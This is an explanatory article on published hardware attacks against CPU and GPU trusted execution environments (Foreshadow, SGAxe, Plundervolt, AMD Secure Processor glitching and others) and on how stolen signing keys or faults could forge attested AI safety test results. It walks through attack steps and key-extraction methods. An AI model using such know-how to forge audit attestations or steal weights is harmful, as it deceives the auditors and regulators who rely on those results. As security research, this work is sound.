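# Physical and side-channel attacks on CPU and GPU trusted execution environments, and what they mean for attested AI safety results

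## What a trusted execution environment promises and how it proves it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer, meant to keep running code and its data hidden and safe even from the machine's owner and whoever controls its software. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build TEEs into their server chips, and cloud providers sell access to them as confidential computing. A TEE can produce an attestation report, a signed statement of what code the machine loaded, which a customer or regulator can check remotely. Researchers have repeatedly read the secrets that TEEs should hide, and in several cases have forged attestation reports.

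Forged reports matter for AI safety when outsiders cannot rerun a safety test. For example, a developer might announce that its model produced toxic output on only 2.4% of the test prompts. The developer will not share the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the auditor will not share the test questions because a developer could train on them. Instead, they load the model, the test code and the questions into a TEE, which runs the test and signs a report linking the score to a hash of each ingredient. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the original. The developer publishes the report, and anyone can check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype and reports the 2.4% figure for a compressed Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, tested on 500 prompts.

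Whether a stranger should believe that number depends on the machine that signed it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term computational integrity for the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality, which keeps the weights and questions secret, is a separate property. A TEE is supposed to provide both.

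### Isolation

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines and can read everything inside them. Each virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists the hypervisor's powers: it can read and write any host memory, choose which physical memory a virtual machine's addresses refer to, pause or copy the machine, inject interrupts and control every device it presents to the machine. TEE designers assume that the hypervisor is hostile and has all of these powers, and they try to make most of them useless.

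The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, though the choice of encryption mode matters a great deal. Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor rearrange encrypted pages or restore old ones, so the processor also checks who owns each page. AMD's chips keep a table of page owners and consult it on memory accesses. Intel's newer design marks protected memory with an ownership bit. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), outside software that tries to read the memory gets only zeros, and a write from outside clears the bit. The processor permanently halts the virtual machine when it next reads the corrupted data.

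None of this keeps the computation running. Whoever controls the hypervisor can switch a TEE off whenever they like, and no vendor promises otherwise.

The smaller of the two kinds of TEE, called an enclave, protects part of one program. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached mass-market processors in 2015, create enclaves. A TEE's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for its protections to hold. Enclaves keep the TCB small by leaving out the operating system, but programmers had to rewrite their software to fit, and early enclaves had too little memory for most machine learning.

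The larger kind protects a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's is SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. A confidential virtual machine can run an unmodified operating system and ordinary machine-learning software. This makes the TCB larger, because it includes the kernel and everything else in the virtual machine. An attacker who finds a bug in any of that software can get in through legitimate channels such as network traffic. SGX remains in use because TDX depends on it for signing.

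Large models also need a GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode, introduced with its Hopper generation, extends the protected area to the GPU and requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

### Measurement

Isolation is of little use to a remote party who cannot tell what is being isolated. As the hypervisor loads software into a TEE, the hardware therefore computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and configuration.

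On SEV-SNP the job falls to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same chip with its own firmware. For each page of initial memory it computes

new digest = SHA-384(current digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step takes in the digest before it, so the final value depends on the whole sequence. Someone who changes one byte, moves a page to a different address or loads the same pages in another order ends up with a different measurement.

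TDX splits the work. One register holds the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, fixed at launch. Four more registers start at zero, and the software inside can only extend them:

new register value = SHA-384(old register value ‖ new entry)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The firmware, which the hardware has already measured, enters a hash of the operating system kernel in one of these registers. The kernel and later software can go on doing the same for whatever they load. Code that runs later can add to a register but cannot erase the trace of what ran before it.

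The hardware's measurement does not cover files that arrive after boot unless the software inside the TEE records them. This matters for the safety test because model weights are far too large to build into the boot image, so they arrive later. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the program inside the TEE receives the encrypted model, decrypts it and computes its hash. The hardware measures the program but not the model, so a reader who believes the model hash in a published result is trusting that program.

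A measurement is also useful only if the verifier, the remote party who checks the report and decides whether to rely on it, knows what value to expect. To get that value, the verifier must rebuild the software from source and compute its hash. The build must be identical byte for byte, and Asad and colleagues point out that a timestamp inside one binary is enough to prevent a match. A match confirms only the software's identity, and the software could still contain a back door.

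### The report and the verifier's checks

When the program inside the TEE requests an attestation report from the hardware, it supplies data to include in the report. TDX and SEV-SNP both allow 64 bytes, which is enough for a hash and little else. If the program needs to include more, it puts the data in a document and submits a hash of the document.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, give a compact account of why this works. Let *f* be a public program, *x* its public input, *s* its secret input and *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*) its output. In the safety test *f* is the testing program, *s* contains the weights and questions, *x* contains their hashes, and *r* is the score. The hardware measures *f* and obtains *m*. The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and submits it. The hardware then signs *m* and *d* together. The verifier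 makes three checks:

- The signature leads back through a series of certificates to the vendor's own key, so a genuine TEE produced the report.
- The value *m* matches the hash of the published program, so *f* is what the machine loaded.
- The value *d* matches the hash of the published *x* and *r*. Since anyone can read in the source code of *f* how it computes *d*, these must be its real input and output.

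Jin and colleagues tried to defeat each check in their own system, which certifies that an AI agent's replies passed through a safety filter. They edited a line of the filter's code ten times, and each time the measurement no longer matched. They altered one random byte of the signed document a hundred times, and the signature failed every time. They also altered a hundred replies, and none matched its hash. These results are mathematically expected, and they test the verifier's arithmetic on the assumption that nobody outside the TEE can sign.

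A careful verifier also sends a random number with its request and checks that the report contains it, which rules out an old report sent again. It rejects firmware with known vulnerabilities, checks the vendor's list of revoked keys and refuses a virtual machine launched in debug mode. It should also require the program to include in the report a hash of the encryption key for their connection. Otherwise, an attacker's machine could forward the request to a genuine TEE elsewhere and present the reply as its own.

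### How Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign

Every one of these checks rests on a signature, and each vendor produces it differently.

Intel's route for TDX has the most stages, because the company reused machinery that it had built for SGX.

1. The confidential virtual machine requests a report. The processor fills in the measurements and firmware versions, and adds a code that only the holder of a certain secret key can compute. That key never leaves the processor, so at this point only the same machine can check the report.
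2. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave supplied by Intel. The quoting enclave has the processor check the code and then signs the report with its attestation key, the private key whose signature makes a report acceptable to a verifier. Intel calls the result a quote, and anyone can check it.
3. The quoting enclave generated that attestation key itself, so a stranger has no reason to trust it yet. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, confirms that it is dealing with a real quoting enclave. It then signs the public half of the attestation key with the machine's provisioning certification key (PCK).
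4. Intel signs a certificate for the PCK when the machine's owner registers the machine with the company.

The verifier follows this path in reverse, from the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK and finally to Intel's root certificate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, notes that the quote includes both intermediate certificates. Because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide requires operators to enable SGX on any machine that will attest TDX. Someone who breaks SGX on a machine can therefore undermine its TDX reports too.

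AMD's chain is shorter. The same Secure Processor that measured the virtual machine also signs the report, with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's VCEK. (Cloud providers that would rather not reveal which chip a customer is using can load a different key, also certified by AMD.)

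The word "versioned" refers to a repair. In AMD's earlier designs each chip had one fixed signing key for life. An attacker could put old, faulty firmware back on the chip, break into it, take the key and then sign reports in which the firmware appeared fully up to date. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the VCEK should prevent this. The factory burns a secret seed into the chip, and the chip's permanent boot code hashes it repeatedly:

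*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *s*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*s*ᵢ)

Firmware with version number *i* receives only a value derived from *s*ᵢ. A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so version 5 can compute the secrets for earlier versions but not for version 6. The chip repeats this procedure for each layer of firmware. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate a newer version, as long as they can't obtain the root seed.

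NVIDIA publishes little about its design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. The factory burns a unique device identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and the device identity key signs a certificate for it. Three more NVIDIA certificates sit above the certificates for these two keys, making a chain of five. The verifying software runs inside the CPU's confidential virtual machine and uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It then compares up to 64 measurements in the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

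The GPU and the confidential virtual machine also exchange data over a connection that the host can watch. Their drivers and firmware agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive session keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in a buffer that the host can read, and the GPU then decrypts it.

An attested test of a large model thus depends on two reports, each verified through a different vendor's root key. A verifier needs both reports and some reason to believe that they describe the same computer.

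### Three ways the promise fails

Attacks on TEEs differ widely in method, but for someone reading a published safety score, what counts is which part of the promise broke.

**Leaked data.** The attacker learns something that the TEE should have hidden, often through a side channel. A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing or memory traffic, that reveals secret data. In the safety test, the attacker might learn the weights or the questions. The program still ran as written and the published score is still correct, but a developer who has seen the questions can train on them, which could make later scores unreliable.

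In an **altered execution** attack, the attacker changes what the program computes after the hardware has measured it, for example by corrupting the memory that holds the running count of toxic answers. Real hardware still signs the report, and the measurement still matches the published code, but the score is wrong. The verifier cannot detect the change because the measurement describes the software as it was at launch.

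**A stolen or misused signing key** is the failure that does the most damage to an attested result. A verifier knows only what the bytes it receives establish about the machine, and a forger can get everything needed to produce those bytes except the signing key. The expected measurement is public because verifiers must be able to compute it, the verifier's random number arrives with the request, and the forger can calculate *d* for any score. A forger who also has the key can fill in the fields and sign them on any computer, with no TEE and no model, and the result will pass every check even though the test never took place.

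*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system for attesting facts about language models, therefore requires a signing key that only the attestation mechanism can reach. Real hardware does not always meet this requirement. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that they extracted the PCK from an Intel server that Intel's own service rated fully up to date. They used it to certify attestation keys they had made, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then produce valid reports for every firmware version, including versions the chip was not running.

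How much a thief can do depends on how high in the chain the stolen secret sits:

| Stolen secret | What the thief can sign |
|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | Quotes in the name of one machine's quoting enclave |
| Intel PCK | Certificates for the thief's own attestation keys, and through them any quote |
| AMD VCEK | Reports for one chip at one firmware version |
| AMD root seed | Reports for one chip at any firmware version |
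| NVIDIA attestation key | Reports for one GPU with one set of firmware |
| NVIDIA device identity key | Certificates for the thief's own GPU attestation keys |

All of these secrets belong to a single machine, but that does little to limit the damage, because many verifiers accept a report from any genuine machine. A forger needs to break only one, and can choose one that they own. The vendor can revoke the stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

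An attacker can misuse attestation without stealing a signing key. In a relay attack, the attacker obtains a real report from a real TEE and presents it as a description of another machine. Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's NVIDIA GPU attestation as their own and ran the workload with no protection.

Vendors exclude many physical attacks from what their TEEs promise to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both place DDR5 memory bus interposition out of scope.

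One of these three failures can also lead to another. A signing key is data inside a TEE, and Chuang and colleagues extracted one by watching encrypted memory traffic while a modified operating system on the host controlled the enclave's pace and forced its data out to memory. An attack that only leaks data can therefore matter even to a developer who cares only about an honest public score, because an attacker who can read the enclave that holds the PCK can forge the score.

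## Leaks and voltage faults inside the processor: the record of Intel SGX

In 2018 researchers used software alone to steal an Intel attestation key, and Intel's attestation service accepted the quotes they forged with it. Researchers stole attestation keys again in 2020 and 2022 through different flaws in the chip. In separate work, researchers lowered the processor's voltage until it made arithmetic errors, which exposed keys and corrupted results. Most of these attacks targeted SGX on older chips, and Intel has responded to the flaws that software can exploit. The attacks still matter because TDX relies on SGX to sign its quotes.

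### Caches and speculative execution

SGX encrypts an enclave's data in main memory but not inside the processor. The processor must decrypt data to compute with it, and it keeps plaintext copies of recently used data in its caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Each core can read its own first-level (L1) cache in a few clock cycles, while reading main memory takes hundreds. A program normally cannot read another program's data from the cache, but it can time its own reads to tell whether the data it read was already cached.

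An attack called Flush+Reload turns this into a side channel. The attacker removes a shared memory location from the cache, lets the victim run, and then times a read of that location. If the read is fast, the victim must have used the location in the meantime. If the victim looks up a table entry whose position depends on a secret key, an attacker who learns which entry it used also learns part of the key.

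The second ingredient is speculative execution. To save time, a processor starts on later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones. If a check fails, the processor discards the later results and restores its registers, but it does not restore the cache. If an instruction that should never have run used a secret value to choose which memory location to load, that location stays in the cache, where the attacker can find it by timing memory accesses.

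Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, used such traces to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. It did not work on enclaves because SGX returns a dummy value, without raising an error, when outside software tries to read enclave memory. The discarded instructions therefore operate only on the dummy value.

### What a hostile operating system can watch

SGX hides the contents of an enclave's memory but leaves the operating system to manage it. The operating system keeps the page tables, which record where each 4 KB page of memory sits and whether software may access it. A hostile operating system can withdraw access to a page. When the enclave next tries to use that page, the processor stops the enclave and reports a page fault. The operating system records the page, restores access and lets the enclave continue. By repeating this for many pages, it can list the pages the enclave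 used, in order.

In an attested safety test, this could reveal individual results. If the testing program handled toxic answers with code on one page and harmless answers with code on another, the operating system could learn whether each answer was judged toxic without decrypting anything.

Timer interrupts give the attacker finer control. A research tool called SGX-Step uses them to pause an enclave after almost every instruction, and at each pause the attacker can check which parts of the cache the enclave has just used. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) points out that SGX does not protect against such side channels, so programmers have to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. The paper's attack, Foreshadow, worked even on enclaves written this way.

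### Foreshadow: from the cache to a forged quote

Foreshadow reads an enclave one byte at a time, in three phases.

1. **Bring the secret into the L1 cache.** The attacker can run the enclave until it uses the data, but a hostile operating system has an easier way. SGX lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out of protected memory when space runs short and bring them back later. The instruction that brings a page back decrypts the whole page into the L1 cache, so the enclave itself need not run at all.
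2. **Read the secret speculatively.** The attacker marks the page as absent in the page table and then tries to read from it. The processor notices the missing page before it reaches the SGX check that would have substituted the dummy value. While the error is pending, the processor still takes the physical address from the page table, looks in the L1 cache and passes on the real byte it finds there. The next instructions use that byte to choose one of 256 slots in the attacker's own array, and load that slot into the cache.
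3. **Recover the value.** The processor raises the error and discards the speculative results. The attacker times a read of each slot, and the one fast read gives the value of the byte.

By adding SGX-Step, the researchers could copy an enclave's entire memory and registers at any point in its run. An ordinary program can mount the basic version of the attack without controlling the operating system, so another customer renting space on the same machine might be able to do so.

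Forging a quote required the attestation key, which Intel's quoting enclave stored on disk in sealed form. Sealing lets an enclave save data between runs by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret fused into the chip and from the enclave's identity. Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to read the quoting enclave's sealing key and then decrypted the attestation key. They could then sign any measurement, including measurements of enclaves that did not exist. Intel's engineers had written the quoting enclave carefully, and it erased sensitive data as soon as it could, but this did not prevent the theft.

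Intel's attestation scheme at the time made the damage worse. Intel had designed quotes not to reveal which machine signed them, to protect users' privacy. A verifier therefore could not tell a forged quote from a genuine one, and a single stolen key made all quotes suspect until Intel revoked the key.

According to the *Foreshadow* project page (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), the flaw affected all of Intel's Core processors with SGX at the time, the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Two teams found it independently and told Intel in January 2018. Intel then found related flaws that could let one virtual machine read data belonging to another or to the hypervisor. The fix required new microcode (the processor's updatable internal instructions) and changes to operating systems and hypervisors. Intel also revoked the stolen attestation keys.

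### Leaks that survived the repairs

These repairs stopped attackers from reading the cache directly. In 2019 researchers found that smaller buffers, which hold data moving between parts of the chip, also leaked. Attackers could read data passing through these buffers but had little control over which data they got. Intel responded with microcode that overwrites the buffers when the processor switches between programs that should not see each other's data.

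*CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that overwriting the leaky buffer clears it but may leave the victim's data in the L1 cache. The attacker can fill the same part of the cache with other data, which pushes the victim's data out towards main memory. The victim's data passes through the leaky buffer on the way, and the attacker reads it there. By choosing which part of the cache to fill, the attacker can also choose what to steal, even long after the victim last used it.

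The method was fast enough to be practical. Slides by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, *CacheOut and SGAxe*, report a leak rate of 2.85 KiB per second, against 0.1 bytes per second for an earlier attack on machines with the same defences. They recovered encryption keys and neural network weights, both from other programs and from other virtual machines, so model developers already had reason to worry about stolen weights.

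In SGAxe, the same team applied this leak to attestation. As in Foreshadow, they obtained the quoting enclave's sealing key and used it to unlock the stored attestation key. According to the project page, *CacheOut*, the machine was fully updated and Intel rated it as trusted. To demonstrate the attack, they ran a Twitter account that signed quotes for anyone who asked, more than 100 of them in two hours. Intel's service kept accepting the key for a month after they published the attack, partly because SGX users had to install BIOS updates before Intel could raise its requirements.

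The slides also describe how a forger could use such a key against the messaging service Signal. Signal stored secret values in enclaves to protect users' backed-up contact lists, because many users would choose only a short PIN. Enclaves on different servers copied these values to one another. An attacker with a stolen attestation key and access to Signal's network could pass off an ordinary program as another enclave and request a copy of all the values. An auditor who sends secret test questions to any machine with a valid quote similarly risks revealing them to an attacker.

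CacheOut affected most Intel processors released before the last quarter of 2018, and some later ones had partial protection from an earlier fix. AMD's chips were unaffected. Intel issued new microcode and planned to invalidate all previous attestation keys, so that machines would need the update to attest again.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could read enclave data without using speculation or timing. Reading some undefined addresses among the registers of the interrupt controller, which manages signals from devices, returned leftover data from a queue between the second-level and last-level caches. This data included plaintext from enclaves. An attacker needs administrator rights to read these addresses, so ordinary systems were mostly safe, but SGX is supposed to protect data even from administrators.

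*ÆPIC Leak* reports an attack that recovered AES, RSA and SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. It affected Intel's 10th-, 11th- and 12th-generation processors. The researchers saw only two short-term remedies, which were to disable the method of accessing the interrupt controller that the attack used, or to stop relying on SGX.

*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) again exploited speculation, this time to leak data from the processor's vector registers, which hold several numbers at once. An instruction called Gather collects scattered values from memory into one of these registers. When it runs speculatively, it can also expose data that another program has left in the internal storage behind these registers. Moghimi stole AES keys from another user's program. Thinkst's *Single Instruction Multiple Data Leaks in Cutting-edge CPUs, AKA Downfall*, an abstract of a talk on the attack, reports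 that it also captured an enclave's sealing key, the kind of secret used to obtain attestation keys in Foreshadow and SGAxe. The flaw affected Core processors from the 6th generation to the 11th, and Intel provided a mitigation, according to TechRepublic's *Downfall Vulnerability Affects Millions of Intel CPUs With Strong Data Leak Impact*.

### Changing the result with a lower voltage

A leak leaves the enclave's computation intact. Lowering the processor's voltage can change the answer.

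Each circuit in a processor needs enough voltage to settle on the right output before the next tick of the clock. Manufacturers nevertheless keep the voltage low, because the power a chip uses grows with the square of the voltage:

power ∝ clock frequency × voltage²

Intel's Core processors let the operating system adjust the voltage through an undocumented control. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control to lower the voltage briefly while an enclave was running. Lowering it too far crashed the machine, but within a narrow range the machine kept running and sometimes computed wrong results.

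Multiplications could give wrong answers, though additions did not. On one chip, 2,883,520 × 8 gave 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160, an error of one binary digit. SGX's memory encryption doesn't protect against this, because the error occurs inside the processor, which then encrypts and authenticates the wrong answer.

One such error can reveal a whole RSA key. An RSA public key includes a number *n* = *p* × *q*, and anyone who learns the secret primes *p* and *q* can compute the private key. To save time, many programs calculate a signature in two halves, one modulo *p* and the other modulo *q*, and then combine them. Let *y* be the correct signature and *y*′ the signature after a fault in the *p* half. The *q* half is still correct, so *y* − *y*′ is a multiple of *q* but not of *p*. Therefore

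*q* = gcd(*y* − *y*′, *n*)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. A variant of this calculation needs only the faulty signature. Murdock and colleagues recovered a full 2048-bit key from an enclave in this way. They also recovered an AES key within a couple of minutes, by comparing correct and faulty encryptions of the same data. When they targeted the instruction that derives SGX's own keys, it produced wrong keys, but they did not work back from these to the chip's master secret.

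Faults can also break programs that have nothing to do with cryptography. Programs often use multiplication to find an item in memory, so a wrong product can make them access the wrong location. In one demonstration, an enclave read from memory that the attacker controlled instead of from its own list of approved developers.

Running a language model is mostly multiplication, so an attacker might corrupt an attested safety test by causing errors in the multiplications after the hardware has measured the program. Getting a particular score would be harder. Random errors in a model's arithmetic seem more likely to produce nonsense than convincing, harmless answers, and the attacker must also avoid crashing the machine. A program could check its own multiplications, but Murdock and colleagues warn that this would slow machine learning considerably.

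Plundervolt worked on all nine SGX processors the team tested, and they concluded that it affected every Core processor with SGX from Skylake onwards. In December 2019, Intel released microcode and BIOS updates that lock the voltage at its default setting (The Hacker News, 2019). The microcode also includes the lock's status in attestation, so a verifier can refuse a machine that still allows software to change the voltage.

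This did not stop an attacker who could open the case. The processor requests its voltage by sending commands over a short set of wires to a regulator chip on the motherboard, and those commands are not cryptographically authenticated. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a device, built for about $30, that sends its own commands over those wires. The device caused faults on three computers with 7th- and 9th-generation Core processors without using the control that Intel had disabled. The team recovered keys from a widely used cryptographic library and from an unmodified sample enclave supplied by Microsoft.

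The device also gave them better timing. In one experiment, which ran a loop many thousands of times, three quarters of the faults fell within 300 repetitions of the same point. The researchers also found a new kind of fault, in which a value written to memory seemed to arrive slightly late and the next instruction used the old value. When this happened in a program that added one to a number and then subtracted one, only the subtraction took effect. The same fault could make a running count of toxic answers too low, although Chen and colleagues did not attack such a program.

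Intel told Chen and colleagues that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. They replied that cloud companies and researchers had widely assumed the opposite. They saw no simple fix. Authenticating the commands sent to the voltage regulator would not help, because an attacker could replace the regulator. A future processor could monitor its own voltage, or an enclave could run critical instructions twice and compare the results.

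### Glitching AMD's secure processor

Voltage attacks reached server chips in 2021, when *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues) demonstrated one on the Secure Processor that measures AMD's confidential virtual machines and signs their reports.

When the Secure Processor starts, it runs boot code that was permanently fixed in the chip at the factory. This code loads a public key from a separate memory chip, checks that it is AMD's key and then uses it to verify the rest of the firmware. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage while the code was checking the key. Most attempts failed and the equipment restarted the machine, but occasionally the boot code accepted the researchers' own key. The Secure Processor would then run any firmware they had signed.

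Fewer than 0.2% of attempts succeeded, but the equipment repeated them automatically. After a few hours of preparation, a success took an average of 13.5 minutes on a first-generation EPYC processor and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one. The parts cost about $42. The attack worked on all three generations of EPYC then on sale: Naples, Rome and Milan.

An attacker can use this access on the machine that hosts the victim. On a Rome processor, Buhren and colleagues installed modified firmware that ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The customer would still see the expected measurement, because the measurement covers the virtual machine and not the Secure Processor's firmware.

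An attacker can also steal the signing keys from a chip of their own and then deceive customers elsewhere. The VCEK, AMD's versioned signing key, should have limited the harm. Buhren and colleagues found that the boot code, after hashing the root seed *s*₂₅₅ down to *s*ᵥ for firmware version *v*, hands two values to the next layer of firmware:

SHA-384(eight zero bytes ‖ *s*ᵥ) and *s*ᵥ₋₁

The current version's signing key comes from the first value, and the second lets the firmware derive keys for older versions. The boot code reads *v* from a label in the firmware file. Normally AMD's signature guarantees that the label is correct, but after the glitch an attacker can write any number there. With the label set to 255, the firmware receives the first value for version 255 and *s*₂₅₄. Hashing *s*₂₅₄ repeatedly gives the secrets for every lower version. The researchers could therefore derive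 their Milan chip's signing keys for all possible firmware versions, including ones that AMD had not yet released.

Buhren and colleagues concluded that existing chips had no easy fix. For future chips, they suggested circuits that detect voltage drops and boot code that repeats important checks. They also proposed deriving the signing key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a key that no verifier accepts. However, even a harmless update would change the key, and AMD's current support for older versions would stop working.

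### What carries over to current servers

The Intel processors in these papers are older than the servers that run TDX, so these specific leaks mostly no longer apply. A verifier can also require many of the fixes, because a quote includes the machine's microcode level. But this protects only against known flaws, and the SGAxe attack extracted the key from a machine that was fully up to date.

A new leak of the same kind would allow forged TDX reports too. Verifiers could trace the forgeries more easily than in 2018, because each TDX quote can be linked to one machine's PCK. Attackers can interrupt an SGX program and watch its memory pages, and a hypervisor has similar powers over a confidential virtual machine.

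There is less evidence about voltage attacks on current servers. The Intel experiments succeeded on desktop and laptop processors, and the one Xeon server chip in the Plundervolt tests, an older model without SGX, did not respond to the software voltage control. AMD's Milan, however, supports SEV-SNP, and no update can change its permanent boot code. Shen and Qin have since broken the same key scheme on Milan without physical access. A verifier that accepts any genuine Milan chip therefore trusts a signature that the chip's owner may be able to forge.

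| Attack | Cause | Secret lost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Speculative reads from the L1 cache | Enclave memory, sealing keys and attestation keys | Microcode and system updates; revoked keys |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Software lowers the voltage | RSA and AES keys; results can also be wrong | Voltage control locked, with its status in attestation |
| SGAxe (2020) | Data leaving the L1 cache passes through a leaky buffer | Enclave memory, sealing keys and attestation keys | Microcode update; new attestation keys |
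| VoltPillager (2020) | Added hardware sends commands to the voltage regulator | Encryption keys; results can also be wrong | None from Intel, which excludes attacks that open the case |
| Glitching of AMD's Secure Processor (2021) | Voltage drop while the boot code checks a key | Signing keys for all firmware versions; virtual machine memory | No easy fix for existing chips |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Interrupt controller returns leftover data | AES, RSA and attestation keys | Turn off memory-mapped access to the controller, or stop relying on SGX |
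| Downfall (2023) | Gather instruction exposes vector register data | AES keys and an SGX sealing key | Mitigation from Intel |

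## How servers encrypt memory, and what they gave up

The leaks inside the processor exposed data that was already in plaintext. The processor encrypts data before sending it to main memory, where its protection depends on the encryption method. Intel's first SGX chips could detect altered or outdated data in memory, but they limited enclaves to less than 100 MB. To protect up to a terabyte, today's servers use a simpler method that produces the same ciphertext every time a program writes the same data to the same address. None of them can detect when someone with access to the memory modules restores old data, and most cannot detect altered data either.

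### Counters, tags and a tree

Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes how the first SGX chips protected memory. The engine handles memory in 64-byte pieces known as cache lines. Each line has a 56-bit counter that advances whenever the processor writes to the line, and the engine computes

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ Eₖ(address ‖ counter)

where Eₖ is the standard cipher AES with a secret key *k*, and ⊕ (exclusive or) combines two strings bit by bit. The same address and counter never occur together twice, so writing the same value again produces an unrelated ciphertext.

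The engine also computes a 56-bit authentication tag from the ciphertext, the address, the counter and further secret keys. An attacker who alters the ciphertext cannot work out the matching tag. However, they could record a line with its tag and counter and put all three back later, and the tag would still match.

To detect when an attacker restores old counters, the engine arranges the counters in a tree. Eight counters share a cache line, and the line has a tag that depends on a counter one level up. Those counters are also grouped eight to a line, and so on up to a final set in 4 KB of storage on the processor chip. An attacker who restores an old counter must also restore the one above it, and eventually one on the chip, which they cannot reach.

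If any tag fails to match, the engine stops all access to memory. The machine hangs and must restart with new keys, so an attacker gets one guess per restart. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on one machine.

Gueron also explains why attestation needs this protection against old data. An attacker could load a forged enclave and record its encrypted code, then load the genuine enclave, wait for the processor to measure it, and overwrite the genuine code with the recording. Without the tree, the processor would run the forged code while reporting the genuine enclave's identity.

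The tree took up memory and time. Of the 128 MB that the engine covered by default, enclaves could use 96 MB, and the rest held mainly counters and tags. Reading one line could require fetching six from memory, although a small cache of counters often reduced that number. In Gueron's test, a program that fitted entirely in protected memory ran 5.5% slower on average and 14% slower in the worst case.

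### Making room for a terabyte

Even at half a byte per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, so it does not fit in 96 MB. Cloud customers also wanted to run whole applications in enclaves, and Intel considered how to extend the tree for them. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) describes two options. Storing more counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, but it also adds memory traffic, which was already slowing programs down.

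Intel instead removed the tree from its server chips. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) gives a memory limit of 256 MB for the original design, here called client SGX. Server SGX, which arrived in 2021, allows 512 GB per processor socket, or 1 TB on a two-socket machine.

Server SGX and TDX use a form of AES called AES-XTS, which cryptographers originally designed for storage devices such as disks. It encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes:

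*C* = Eₖ₁(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext, *k*₁ is the secret encryption key, and *T* is a secret value, known as a tweak, that the processor derives from the block's physical address. AMD's SEV-SNP uses the same formula under the name XEX. Because *T* differs between addresses, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. The formula has no counter, so the processor has nothing extra to store, fetch or check. But *T* stays the same until the machine restarts, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext every time until then.

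### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to one address, and nothing else in the 16-byte block changes. Someone watching the memory might see the following (the ciphertexts are invented):

| Write | Value | Client SGX | AES-XTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3e91… | a7c4… |
| Second | 1 | d05b… | 19f2… |
| Third | 0 | 8867… | a7c4… |

With client SGX, the observer learns only that the program wrote three times. With AES-XTS, they also learn that the second write changed the value and the third restored it. They still cannot tell which ciphertext encrypts 0 or recognise a 0 at another address.

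An attacker can identify a value from its ciphertext if they know when the program stored that value before. In AMD's (2022) example, the attacker knows that a program stores 0 at a certain moment. They record the ciphertext, and whenever it reappears at the same address, they know that the value is 0 again.

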